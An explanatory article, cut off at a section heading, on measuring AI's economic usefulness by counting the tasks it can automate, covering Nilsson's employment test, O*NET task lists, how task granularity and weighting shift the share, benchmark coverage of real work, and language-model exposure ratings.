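# Counting the Tasks an AI System Can Automate as a Measure of Economically Useful Capability

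## What it means to count the tasks an AI can do

Task counting is a way to measure how useful an AI system is at work. Someone takes a list of tasks that people do for pay, finds out which of them the system can do to an acceptable standard, and reports the number or the share. The result is meant to show how much paid work an AI could do, whereas most of the figures that AI companies publish about their models measure something else.

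A task here is a unit of work with a recognisable output. Reconciling a company's bank account is a task, and its output is a ledger in which every entry either matches the bank statement or carries an explanation. An occupation is a set of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, reconciles accounts, enters invoices, runs the payroll and phones customers who pay late. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

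An AI automates a task when it does the whole task with no human contribution beyond the request. If a bookkeeper asks for the March reconciliation and files the result without changing it, the AI has automated that task. If the AI proposes matches and the bookkeeper corrects the wrong ones, it has augmented the bookkeeper, who works faster. A system could augment every task on a list and automate none of them, so anyone counting tasks has to specify which of the two they mean. Most attempts at automation now use agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser, files and programs. An agent can download the statement, open the ledger, match the entries and save the result, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do so.

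### Why a benchmark score is not an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. For example, if a benchmark has 500 mathematics problems with known answers, a model that solves 450 of them scores 90%. The score is exact, but an employer can't do much with it because it doesn't measure how much of a job the model can do.

Even a test that closely resembles the job can fail to show that a model can do it. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to track AI progress, gives the example of the bar exam. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the exam but lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Later models are far better at both, but there is still a gap between exam and practice because the questions refer only to what is in the booklet. This makes them easy to mark,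 but it also lets a model succeed by methods that don't carry over to a client's case. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, attributes the problem to the purpose of such tests. Their designers wanted to tell people apart, and assumed that everyone who took the test shared the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner can assume that a person who knows contract law will also remember what a client asked for last week, but has to check whether an AI will.

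Developers also end up tuning their models to fixed test sets, at least indirectly, and each set covers only a narrow range of abilities, as *How to test for artificial general intelligence* points out. A benchmark has to run quickly, automatically and often, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this restricts it to "clean" and close-ended items. In February 2026 the writer, who works at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from the job instead. One agent rebuilt the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. Another model drafted an article, received about forty comments over two rounds, and still left so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform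 Substack and to the group's own website, about two hours of what the writer called mostly boring grunt work. The most successful agent copied the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes.

Three tasks from one person's job are only anecdotal evidence, and models have improved considerably since February. But Epoch AI has since run a larger exercise of the same kind, with similar results. Its *AI adoption and use* (October 2026) reports that frontier models do well-defined tasks reliably but fail in the more open-ended parts.

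Task counts are open to the same criticism, because a list of tasks becomes a benchmark once somebody turns it into test items with a marking scheme. Epoch AI makes this complaint about GDPval, OpenAI's test on samples of professional work, on which models matched human experts while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. But a task list does provide a meaningful denominator, because its items represent work that somebody pays for.

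### Nilsson's employment test

The proposal to measure AI this way goes back at least to 2005, when Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and early leader of the field, published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in *AI Magazine*. Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text can't tell it from a person, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. Nilsson's measure of progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (reprinted by the Foresight Institute).

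Nilsson's argument for the replacement is that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans can do, including the jobs people work at. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and asked what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs. To show the range of work involved, the article printed 22 entries from a public list of job titles, among them financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008).

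The fraction of tasks an AI can do also has an advantage over the Turing test as a measure. The Turing test gives a pass or fail result, and a machine can pass by being good at seeming human, which is not a skill employers are looking for. The fraction can rise from 2% to 5% to 40%, and each increase is meaningful on its own.

Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs that machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them. *What is AGI?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, records that Nilsson first wrote of machines performing jobs and later settled for whether "we have the capability to automate them". He made the change partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

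The other refinement is that the score should belong to a single general-purpose system. Engineers could in principle reach a high fraction with a thousand special-purpose machines, one for each job. Nilsson instead wanted "educable" systems with extensive but minimal built-in abilities, which people could teach any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) recalls two earlier versions of the idea that predate the test: a 1995 proposal for "habile" systems, which would learn to use tools as people do, and a 1996 challenge to build a robot errand-runner for an ordinary office building. The occupants would give the robot tasks that its programmers had not anticipated, and it would have to learn them on the spot and work for a year without going back to the factory. A task count that adds up the successes of many separate products therefore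 does not measure what Nilsson had in mind, so a careful report gives the score of one named system.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted Nilsson's statement as their goal for the field. They thought it practically impossible to measure general intelligence comprehensively and in fine detail, and a high-level goal was the best they could agree on. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the goal. They argued that programs already beat people in many areas, so human level is in some ways too low a target, and that the world has no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that people will want machines that cost less than employees however many humans there are. His point that the demand is for the work seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the employment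 test easier to defend as a measure of economic usefulness than as a definition of intelligence.

One difficulty with the test is that its result depends on whether it counts jobs or tasks. If every job on the list consists of ten tasks and a machine can do nine of the ten in each, it can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. Nilsson's test counts jobs, but the article's summary refers to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". Later work has mostly counted tasks. This measure shows progress long before a machine can do any whole job, so a high share of tasks doesn't mean that any job has been automated.

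MIRI suggested running the employment test by drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. MIRI acknowledged that probably no single human could pass a long list of these exams. The proposal also has the earlier problem, because the bar exam is a vocational exam.

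### Definitions by economic value, and milestones from real work

The best-known version of the economic idea is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018), which defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's wording because machines must outperform people rather than just do acceptable work, but looser because "most" work is enough. The phrase "economically valuable" also implies that some work counts for more than other work. But the charter doesn't list the work or explain how to add up its value, so nobody can use it to compute a number. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition.

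Mustafa Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed measuring what an AI earns instead of counting the tasks it can do. Earnings are easy to count, but an AI could pass with one lucrative trick, and we would then learn little about the breadth of what it can do.

*Toward Better AI Milestones* makes the fullest case for using real work. It argues that a good milestone is clearly defined, indicates real impact on the economy, bears directly on the question of interest, and has no degenerate solutions, such as the book a computer program "wrote" that was published in 1984 and sold as a curiosity. One candidate is the percentage of open issues (requested fixes and improvements) in public software projects that an AI can resolve. Another is the percentage of jobs on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork that it can handle.

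The essay then identifies a flaw in both. Once AI can resolve an issue, somebody will use AI to resolve it, and the issue leaves the list. The issues still open are the ones current AI can't resolve, so the measured percentage stays near zero however capable the models become. Counting the closed issues that AI resolved without help avoids this, but it gives a late and noisy signal and can't assess a newly released model. Freezing the list on a given day works better in theory, but the solutions leak into the training data of later models, and the project's maintainers, who would have to judge the answers, can't be kept as they were on that day. A frozen list also keeps giving a machine credit for work that nobody wants any more, as with Nilsson's buggy whips. Because the set of useful tasks changes over time, any task count needs to give the date of its list.

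### The measure written out

Take a list of N tasks and number them i = 1 to N. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system produces an acceptable output when it receives a fresh instance of task i (the April accounts, when everyone has already seen it do March). Let t be the reliability that a task must reach to count, and let wᵢ be the weight of task i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

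- the task count is C = the number of tasks with pᵢ ≥ t
- the task share is S = C / N
- the weighted task share is W = the sum of wᵢ over the tasks with pᵢ ≥ t

The plain share is the special case in which every task has weight 1/N. The full pass mark has two parts. The first is the standard for an acceptable output, which someone must set before anyone can estimate pᵢ. The second is t, which is how often the system must meet that standard.

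This example uses two imaginary models and an imaginary office with ten tasks that fill a 40-hour week. Each task's weight is its weekly hours divided by 40. The threshold t is 0.9, and figures that reach it are in bold.

| Task | Hours a week | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine customer emails | 8 | 0.85 | **0.96** |
| Enter supplier invoices | 7 | 0.70 | **0.97** |
| Reconcile the bank account | 6 | 0.80 | **0.95** |
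| Write the sales report | 5 | **0.91** | 0.75 |
| Phone customers who pay late | 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Schedule meetings | 3 | **0.95** | 0.85 |
| Write up minutes | 2 | **0.97** | 0.88 |
| Book travel | 2 | **0.92** | 0.80 |
| Proofread letters | 1 | **0.99** | **0.98** |
| Format slides | 1 | **0.93** | 0.86 |

Model A passes six of the ten tasks and Model B passes four, so A leads on the count and on the share, 60% to 40%. But A's six tasks take up 14 hours of the 40-hour week and B's four take up 22. Weighting the tasks by hours puts B ahead, 55% to 35%. An office manager who wants to free up time should prefer B, at least if hours are the right weights.

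Count and share rank two models the same way if both are tested on the same list, because both counts are divided by the same N. The rankings can differ when the lists differ, which happens easily when each developer reports its own results. Suppose B's developer leaves out scheduling, travel, slides and phone calls because they are too awkward to test. B then passes four of the remaining six tasks, a share of 67%, which is higher than A's 60% even though A still passes more tasks.

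The pass mark matters just as much. At t = 0.8 the two models tie at eight tasks each, and at t = 0.95 B leads 4 to 3. The average success rate, which a typical benchmark would report, is 83% for A and 84% for B. The count also doesn't change when a model improves at a task but stays below the pass mark. If A's success rate at phoning late payers rose from 0.30 to 0.85, its average would rise by more than five points, but its count would stay at six.

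All of these rankings come from one table of success rates, which in practice the measurer has to build. The measurer must choose the list of tasks and how finely to divide the work, since "do the bookkeeping" could be one task or thirty. The evidence for each pᵢ may be an expert's judgement, a test of the system on examples, or records of what people already delegate to it, and these need not agree. The pass mark can reasonably be lower for a proofread letter than for a payroll. Hours are only one possible weight. Weighting by wages would favour the work of highly paid people, and a firm that is short of cash might give the most weight to the phone calls that neither model can make.

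## Drawing up the list of tasks

A task share is a fraction of the tasks on a list, so the list matters as much as the AI. Most researchers take their list from O*NET, which the National Center for O*NET Development maintains for the US Department of Labor. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) reports 18,796 task statements for the May 2026 release, the same total as in the previous section, while O*NET's *Task Statements*, the file for the newest release, has 18,838. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so if accountants and budget analysts both write monthly reports, the list has two tasks.

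### How O*NET is built

Analysts write and revise the task statements mainly from what they find online, because O*NET says this is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers directly. A survey contractor then samples workplaces and employees within them, sometimes adding names from a professional association's membership list (O*NET's *Supporting Statement B* describes the procedure). For some occupations, experts answer the survey instead. Respondents rate whether each task is relevant to the job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and otherwise "supplemental". O*NET (2024) reports using larger samples and relying more on experts to make up for falling response rates.

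Some of these ratings are rough. In one example from the *Data Dictionary*, 61 workers reported how often they did a task. An estimated 83% do it daily, but the confidence interval runs from 50% to 96%.

A hierarchy of work activities that cut across occupations sits above the task statements. It has 2,087 detailed activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. For example, the detailed activity "Study details of musical compositions" falls under the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which falls under the general activity "Getting Information". Links from task statements to detailed activities let researchers compare work in different occupations.

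The statements vary greatly in size. One task for cardiologists is "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements", which is a single calculation. One for survey researchers is "Support, plan, and coordinate operations for single or multiple surveys", which could take years. Facilities managers "Plan, administer, and control budgets for contracts, equipment, and supplies", which combines three activities and three kinds of spending. A plain count treats each of these as one task. Révai, Staneva and Baret, writing for the OECD, add that such one-line descriptions give little information about difficulty. Like exams designed for people, they may also omit abilities that every healthy person is assumed to have, such as sight.

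### Where one task ends and the next begins

Work has no fixed boundaries between tasks, so whoever draws up the list has to choose them. The bookkeeper from the previous section had four tasks: reconciling accounts, entering invoices, running the payroll and phoning customers who pay late. Suppose an AI can automate only the invoices, a task share of 25%. A second researcher describes the same job in more detail and replaces "enter invoices" with seven tasks: open the supplier's email, save the attachment, read off the amount, match the invoice to an order, choose an account code, type the entry and file the document. The AI can do all seven, because it could already enter invoices. The list now has ten tasks and the AI automates seven, so its share rises to 70%, although neither the AI nor the bookkeeper's work has changed.

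If the researcher had split the phone calls into seven pieces instead, and the AI could do none of them, the share would have dropped to 10%. In general, suppose an AI automates k tasks out of n:

- Splitting one of those k tasks into m pieces changes the share to (k + m − 1) / (n + m − 1), which approaches 1 as m grows.
- Splitting a task the AI can't do into m pieces it can't do changes the share to k / (n + m − 1), which approaches 0.

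So unless the AI can do everything or nothing, a researcher who is free to choose the divisions can get almost any share.

How finely the tasks are divided can affect the count even when nobody is cheating. Hard tasks usually contain easy pieces. An AI that can't talk a customer into paying may still be able to find the phone number and write up the call, so with a finer list it tends to get credit for parts of tasks that it can't finish. A finer list can also hide errors that build up across steps. If an AI gets each of the seven invoice steps right 97% of the time, every step clears a threshold of 90%. But if the errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right only 0.97⁷ ≈ 81% of the time, which is below the threshold.

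Activities can be split into much smaller steps. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) had several language models break O*NET's detailed activities into "micro-actions" and vote on the results. This produced 15,817 micro-actions for 1,961 activities, or about eight each. In their opening example, a plumber's repair of a burst pipe is one activity that splits into about a dozen steps. A language model can already handle some of them, such as the booking and the invoice, but no deployed system can crawl under the sink.

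The choice of unit has also affected published estimates. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) compares two well-known ones. Frey and Osborne, who rated whole occupations, estimated that 47% of American work was at high risk of automation, while Arntz and colleagues, who allowed for differences in tasks, estimated 9%. According to Révai and colleagues, both estimates started from the same expert judgements about 70 occupations.

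### Ways to make the count less arbitrary

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same official list. Two researchers then can't get 25% and 70% for the same bookkeeper, and two models' counts become comparable. But the boundaries between tasks and the level of detail are still arbitrary. O*NET has 13 tasks for economists, and the international classification ISCO-08 has 12. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) extracted tasks from 2,818 job adverts for economists and found 24,048 distinct ones.

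Official lists also change. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, count twelve quarterly updates to O*NET since 2023 that added, removed or re-rated tasks. Some of these revisions reflect changes in the work, and others only changes in wording. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) sorts old statements into those that stayed the same, declined, merged into a broader task or split into several, with a further category for measurement noise. According to its instructions, a missing statement isn't in itself evidence of decline, because O*NET's statements are representative examples and not a complete inventory. This is a serious limitation for task shares, because an AI that can do 30% of the statements may be able to do more or less than 30% of the work.

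If tasks are weighted by working time, splitting the bookkeeper's invoice task into seven doesn't change the share. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) defines the size of a piece of work by the time and energy it takes, and by that definition the seven small tasks are together no bigger than the original. If invoices take 10 of the bookkeeper's 40 hours, the seven tasks together also take 10 hours, and the weighted share stays at 25%. Splitting a hard task still raises the share if some of the pieces are easy, but only by the time those pieces take.

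O*NET doesn't record how many hours workers spend on each task. Its frequency scale has seven steps, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more", and doesn't cover how long a task lasts. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a language model to split each O*NET task into subtasks and estimate what percentage of the time each one takes, with the percentages summing to 100. Weighting by time is the right calculation, but these weights are a model's guesses. Gao and Huang don't weight by time. They found that about 36% of their micro-actions are generic steps such as reviewing, documenting and following up, and they caution that this is a share of steps, not of working time.

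The third option is to count at a coarser level, such as the 332 intermediate activities. This removes duplicates and makes testing affordable. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) uses a few tasks to stand for skills that many occupations share, because studying thousands of tasks would cost too much. But it's unclear what passing at this level would mean. Getting information, for example, includes both looking up a share price and interviewing a witness, and an AI's success at the first is poor evidence that it can do the second.

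Weighting tasks by time seems the best of the three in principle, even if the hours are rough estimates. At a minimum, the list should stay fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher count reflects a better AI or a different list.

### What a list of today's jobs leaves out

Task lists omit some work because nobody can write it down as an item. Lund and colleagues name tacit knowledge, relationships and workflow. They also quote Eloundou and co-authors, who produced the most widely used ratings of O*NET tasks, as warning that their own analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a breakdown into tasks does not represent how people do most of the work in an occupation.

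Coordination is easy to miss for a similar reason. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to set the service dates for a group of staff after a merger. Working out a date is trivial once the employee has the facts. But these may be scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of the sources contradict each other or are confidential. A task list would include only "determine service dates" and omit the coordination, which is most of the difficulty.

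The order of tasks might also matter, since an AI that does three consecutive steps needs fewer hand-offs than one that does three scattered ones. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) tested whether it matters how scattered the AI-exposed tasks are within an occupation. Across 871 occupations, none of its three main estimates was distinguishable from zero.

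Lists of existing jobs also miss tasks that don't exist yet, which economists call "new work". *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. It also found that new work tends to appear where technology complements what an occupation produces, and that automation slows it down. The 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane that started the task-based approach had predicted that cheaper machines would increase demand for people to develop, manage and monitor them.

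AI is creating tasks of this kind, such as checking a model's output. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET handles them. Workers and experts write in suggestions, analysts turn some of them into statements, and later surveys collect ratings. The May 2026 release had 328 new or revised statements waiting for future surveys. The wait can be long. One excerpt from O*NET's file of these statements includes a 2011 entry on employee safety training alongside entries from 2024. Lund and colleagues also point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, who do the labelling and rating used to train AI models.

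Suppose AI automates four of an office's ten tasks, and the staff take on two new ones: checking its work and correcting its mistakes. The AI's share is 40% on the original list. On a list that adds the new tasks, it is 4 out of 12, or 33%. On a list of only the tasks staff still do, it is 0 out of 8, or 0%. All three figures are correct, but the last has the same problem as the open software issues in the previous section.

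A list of human tasks leaves out work that no human does. Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. A search engine, for instance, records and retrieves web pages on a scale that no person could. Since no person did this work before, a task count would omit what may be the search engine's most valuable ability.

### Physical work and the denominator

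A language model without a robot can't do physical tasks. If the list includes them, the share of tasks the model can automate can't exceed the digital share of the list, but if it leaves them out, the model can reach 100% without being able to repair a pipe. Either choice is reasonable as long as the report states it, but deciding which tasks are digital also takes a lot of judgement.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* kept only tasks that people can finish on a computer, that they do more than once a month, and that belong to occupations which mainly involve computers. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used the same two computer tests, applied by the same language model, but found on inspection that the model had sometimes excluded occupations, such as nursing, that other researchers regard as exposed to AI. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya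 and colleagues, 2026) made a third selection. The last column of the table shows what share of each list an imaginary AI would automate if it automated 2,000 tasks, all of which appear on every list.

| List | Occupations | Tasks | Share for 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All O*NET statements | 923 | 18,796 | 11% |
| *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* | 512 | 10,131 | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | 743 | 5,806 | 34% |
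| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | 287 | 2,131 | 94% |

Filters like these tend to make the AI look more capable than it is. Asking whether a person could finish a task on a computer is close to asking whether an AI agent could attempt it, so the filter mostly removes tasks the AI would have failed. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this bias in their comparison with the labour market by including physical work and reporting separately how much of each field is digital.

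### Official lists, practitioners' tasks and bought projects

Researchers can't test an AI on an O*NET task statement alone, because the statement comes with no files, client or output to grade. An official list is useful for breadth and for the denominator, but a test needs concrete instances of each task, which come mostly from practitioners or from a market.

Practitioners who write tasks from their own work can supply the documents and describe what a good result looks like. GDPval is the best-known benchmark built this way. But the people who commission the tasks decide what to ask for. *JobBench* (2026) asks experts which workflows they most want to hand over, and contrasts this with choosing tasks for their economic value. An AI could do well on such a list but be of little use for the parts of the job that people prefer to keep, or do poorly on the list but be useful for those parts.

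Tests such as the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Lancer use freelance projects instead. Unlike a task statement, a project's price is evidence that somebody wanted the work. But clients hire freelancers for work that a stranger can do from a written brief, so lists drawn from freelance markets underrepresent work that depends on knowing the organisation, such as running a weekly team meeting.

Wang and colleagues compared how widely such tests spread over O*NET. GDPval's 220 tasks span 47.8% of its work domains, the most of any benchmark they examined. SWE-Lancer is a list of software jobs, so its 198 tasks predictably span only 8.7%. The Remote Labor Index spans 21.7%, but they had only nine of its projects to map, too few to judge the whole index.

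### Which kinds of work AI benchmarks cover

The same study is the broadest attempt so far to relate AI agent benchmarks to human work. Wang and colleagues sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 items in 43 benchmarks and used a language model to match each one to O*NET's occupations and activities. Human annotators agreed with the model's matches about 90% of the time.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmark items, although the field has only 7.6% of US employment. By the study's estimate, management is 88% digital but gets 1.4% of the items, and legal work is 70% digital but gets 0.3%. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and hardly cover dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, since the work the benchmarks favor is easy to specify and check.

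Their headline coverage figures look much better than this. Together the benchmarks cover 13 of O*NET's 23 job families (56.5% of domains) and 35 of its 41 general activities (85.4% of skills). But a single item is enough to cover a category, so the figures measure only whether a kind of work appears in the benchmarks, not how well they test it.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks onto the same 41 activities and finds matches for only 24. The other 17 are physical and managerial. Some of the matches are loose. One of the two benchmarks for "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is the bar exam, and several of the 21 for "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

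Narrow coverage is also easy to overlook when a benchmark reports a score for each occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that frontier models score 0.88 for economists, but the questions involve only two of the ten intermediate activities relevant to the occupation.

Barres and colleagues looked for coordination instead of occupations. They had a language model read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and record whether each paper described its benchmark as including any of six organisational conditions, such as divided authority, scattered information or dependence on other people's tasks. Only 118 (23%) did. Knowledge held by colleagues is reported for four benchmarks and tacit knowledge for two. The true figures could be higher, because some benchmarks may include conditions that their papers don't describe. The share with at least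 one reported condition rose from one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 to 42 of the 129 from 2026.

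## Counting by expert judgement of each task

The cheapest way to find out which tasks on a list an AI can do is to have a person or a language model read each task statement and give an opinion, without testing an AI on the task itself. Most of these ratings measure exposure, meaning how far AI could speed up a task or take it over. Frey and Osborne's experts rated whole occupations, but raters now mostly judge O*NET's task statements one at a time.

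### The halving test

The current method comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with access to a language model, and decide whether the model would cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Each task then gets one of three labels:

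- E0 (no exposure): the model saves less than half the time or makes the output worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model alone, through a chat window, saves at least half the time.
- E2 (exposure through software): the model alone isn't enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software built on it that would be.

Raters used a fourth label, E3, for tasks that need image capabilities, and the authors added these to E2.

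The instructions also describe the model, which reads and writes only text, takes in at most 2,000 words, and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. Summarising a medium-length document is therefore E1, while searching a company's own files is E2. Repairing faulty products is E0 because it is manual work. Prescribing medication as an allergist is E2, although a person still has to make the final decision.

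The study has two sets of labels. One comes from the authors and from annotators who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models for OpenAI. They mostly rated O*NET's detailed activities, and the authors applied those labels to the tasks. The other comes from an early version of GPT-4, which labelled all 19,265 task statements directly. The authors call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could easily understand it, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

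### Three ways to add up the labels

An occupation's score depends on how much credit an E2 task gets. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three sums, which give it no credit (α), half credit (β) or full credit (ζ). If an occupation has n tasks, of which n₁ are E1 and n₂ are E2, and every task has equal weight, then:

- α = n₁ / n
- β = (n₁ + ½n₂) / n
- ζ = (n₁ + n₂) / n

Interpreters and translators, for example, score 76.5% on α and 82.4% on β by the human labels. The paper doesn't print the labels behind these figures, but both would result if the occupation had 17 tasks, with 13 labelled E1, two E2 and two E0. Then α would be 13/17, β 14/17 and ζ 15/17, or 88.2%.

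Translators' scores vary little because the model alone already helps with most of their tasks. Across the economy the choice matters far more, as the human labels show:

| Sum | Credit for E2 | Translators | All tasks | Workers in occupations that score about half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | none | 76.5% | 15% | 3% |
| β | half | 82.4% | 31% | 19% |
| ζ | full | 88.2% | 47% | 49% |

The study's best-known figures use β. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These descriptions are imprecise because β isn't a share of tasks. An occupation with only E2 tasks would score 50%, even though the model alone couldn't halve the time for any of them.

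Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, repeated the calculation with GPT-4's labels. Using the same labels throughout, they found that 5.5 million Americans are in occupations that score above 50% if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million at half credit and 74.1 million at full credit. They argue that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much weight to give today to software that nobody has built.

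Some of that software now exists, which settles part of the question. In their own instructions, Mouchel and colleagues count web browsing and work in office programs as things a standard AI system can do. They gave seven language models these instructions and background material about each task. The models put 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, where GPT-4 had put 41%, and six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had.

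### Rating what AI can do end to end

A bookkeeper could be 100% exposed without having a single task automated, because halving the time a task takes doesn't automate it. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. In their trial labelling, the halving threshold corresponded closely to whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, but somebody still has to do the rest. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven exposure models, some of which estimate speed-ups while others estimate the share of a job that AI can fully automate.

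*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) uses a measure closer to a task count. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 19,265 O*NET task statements from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means a leading language model with typical tools can do the task end to end at a professional standard, and 0 means it can't do the task. Scores in between mean it can do part of the task or needs substantial human involvement. The scores don't account for cost or whether the law would allow a model to do the task. Computing payment schedules scored 95, reviewing manuscripts for publication scored 82, and inspecting finished dies for defects scored 6.

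The mean score is 36 across all occupations and 49 in white-collar ones. A mean of 36 does not imply that 36% of tasks are automated. Ten tasks that each score 50 have the same mean as five that score 100 and five that score 0, but AI can finish none of the tasks in the first group and half of those in the second. To turn these scores into a task count, someone has to choose a pass mark and count the tasks above it.

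### What agreement between raters establishes

Gan also had the model give each statement a second score, for whether the worker mainly produces something (execution) or mainly judges it (evaluation). This second score is the one that two other language models checked, by independently scoring 500 statements. Their scores correlated at 0.99 with each other, and their consensus correlated at 0.92 with the original model's scores.

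Four people also scored a random sample of 200 statements. They disagreed a great deal. Any two of them differed by 24 points on average, and their scores had a mean correlation of only 0.52. But the average of all four had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's score. Gan then left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the model predicted the average of the other three. The model predicted it better every time.

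This is good evidence that a language model can apply a definition about as consistently as a person. It doesn't validate the end-to-end score, which Gan compared only with other measures. In white-collar occupations, that score correlates at 0.80 with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings, which are also opinions, and at 0.48 with people's use of Claude.

A human check of the end-to-end score would also prove less. Careful readers can settle by agreement whether "inspect finished dies" describes producing or judging, because that depends on what the words mean. But four people who have never tried using an AI to inspect a die can agree about whether it can and all be wrong, and so can several language models trained on much the same text.

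Agreement rates can also make raters look more reliable than they are. In *GPTs are GPTs*, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. But people gave that label to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%, so two raters who labelled tasks at random at those rates would agree in 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 75% of cases. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was 0.22. It rose to 0.59 for β, so the raters agreed more on whether a task was exposed at all than on whether the exposure required extra software.

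Two raters' scores can be highly correlated even if one rater gives higher scores on average. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Claude models scored the same 3,666 tasks for how much AI could help. Their scores had a correlation of 0.76, but one model's scores were 8.6 points higher on average. This gap matters little to an economist ranking occupations by exposure, but it matters for a count because the higher-scoring model will put many more tasks above any fixed pass mark.

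Measured exposure can vary widely with the model that rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave Eloundou and colleagues' instructions to three newer models. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement fell as low as 57%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Changing the rater also moved an estimate of AI's effect on employment across US counties from significantly negative to positive but not statistically significant. Lund and colleagues point out that the models disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work.

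Some findings stay the same when the rater changes. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models from different companies rate the same 17,951 tasks for how well AI could learn them by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The scores had broadly the same relationship to existing measures of AI exposure whichever model did the rating. For a task count, though, disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement. If three raters estimate that the same AI system can automate 10%, 50% and 80% of economists' tasks, at least two of them are wrong.

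### The Iceberg Index

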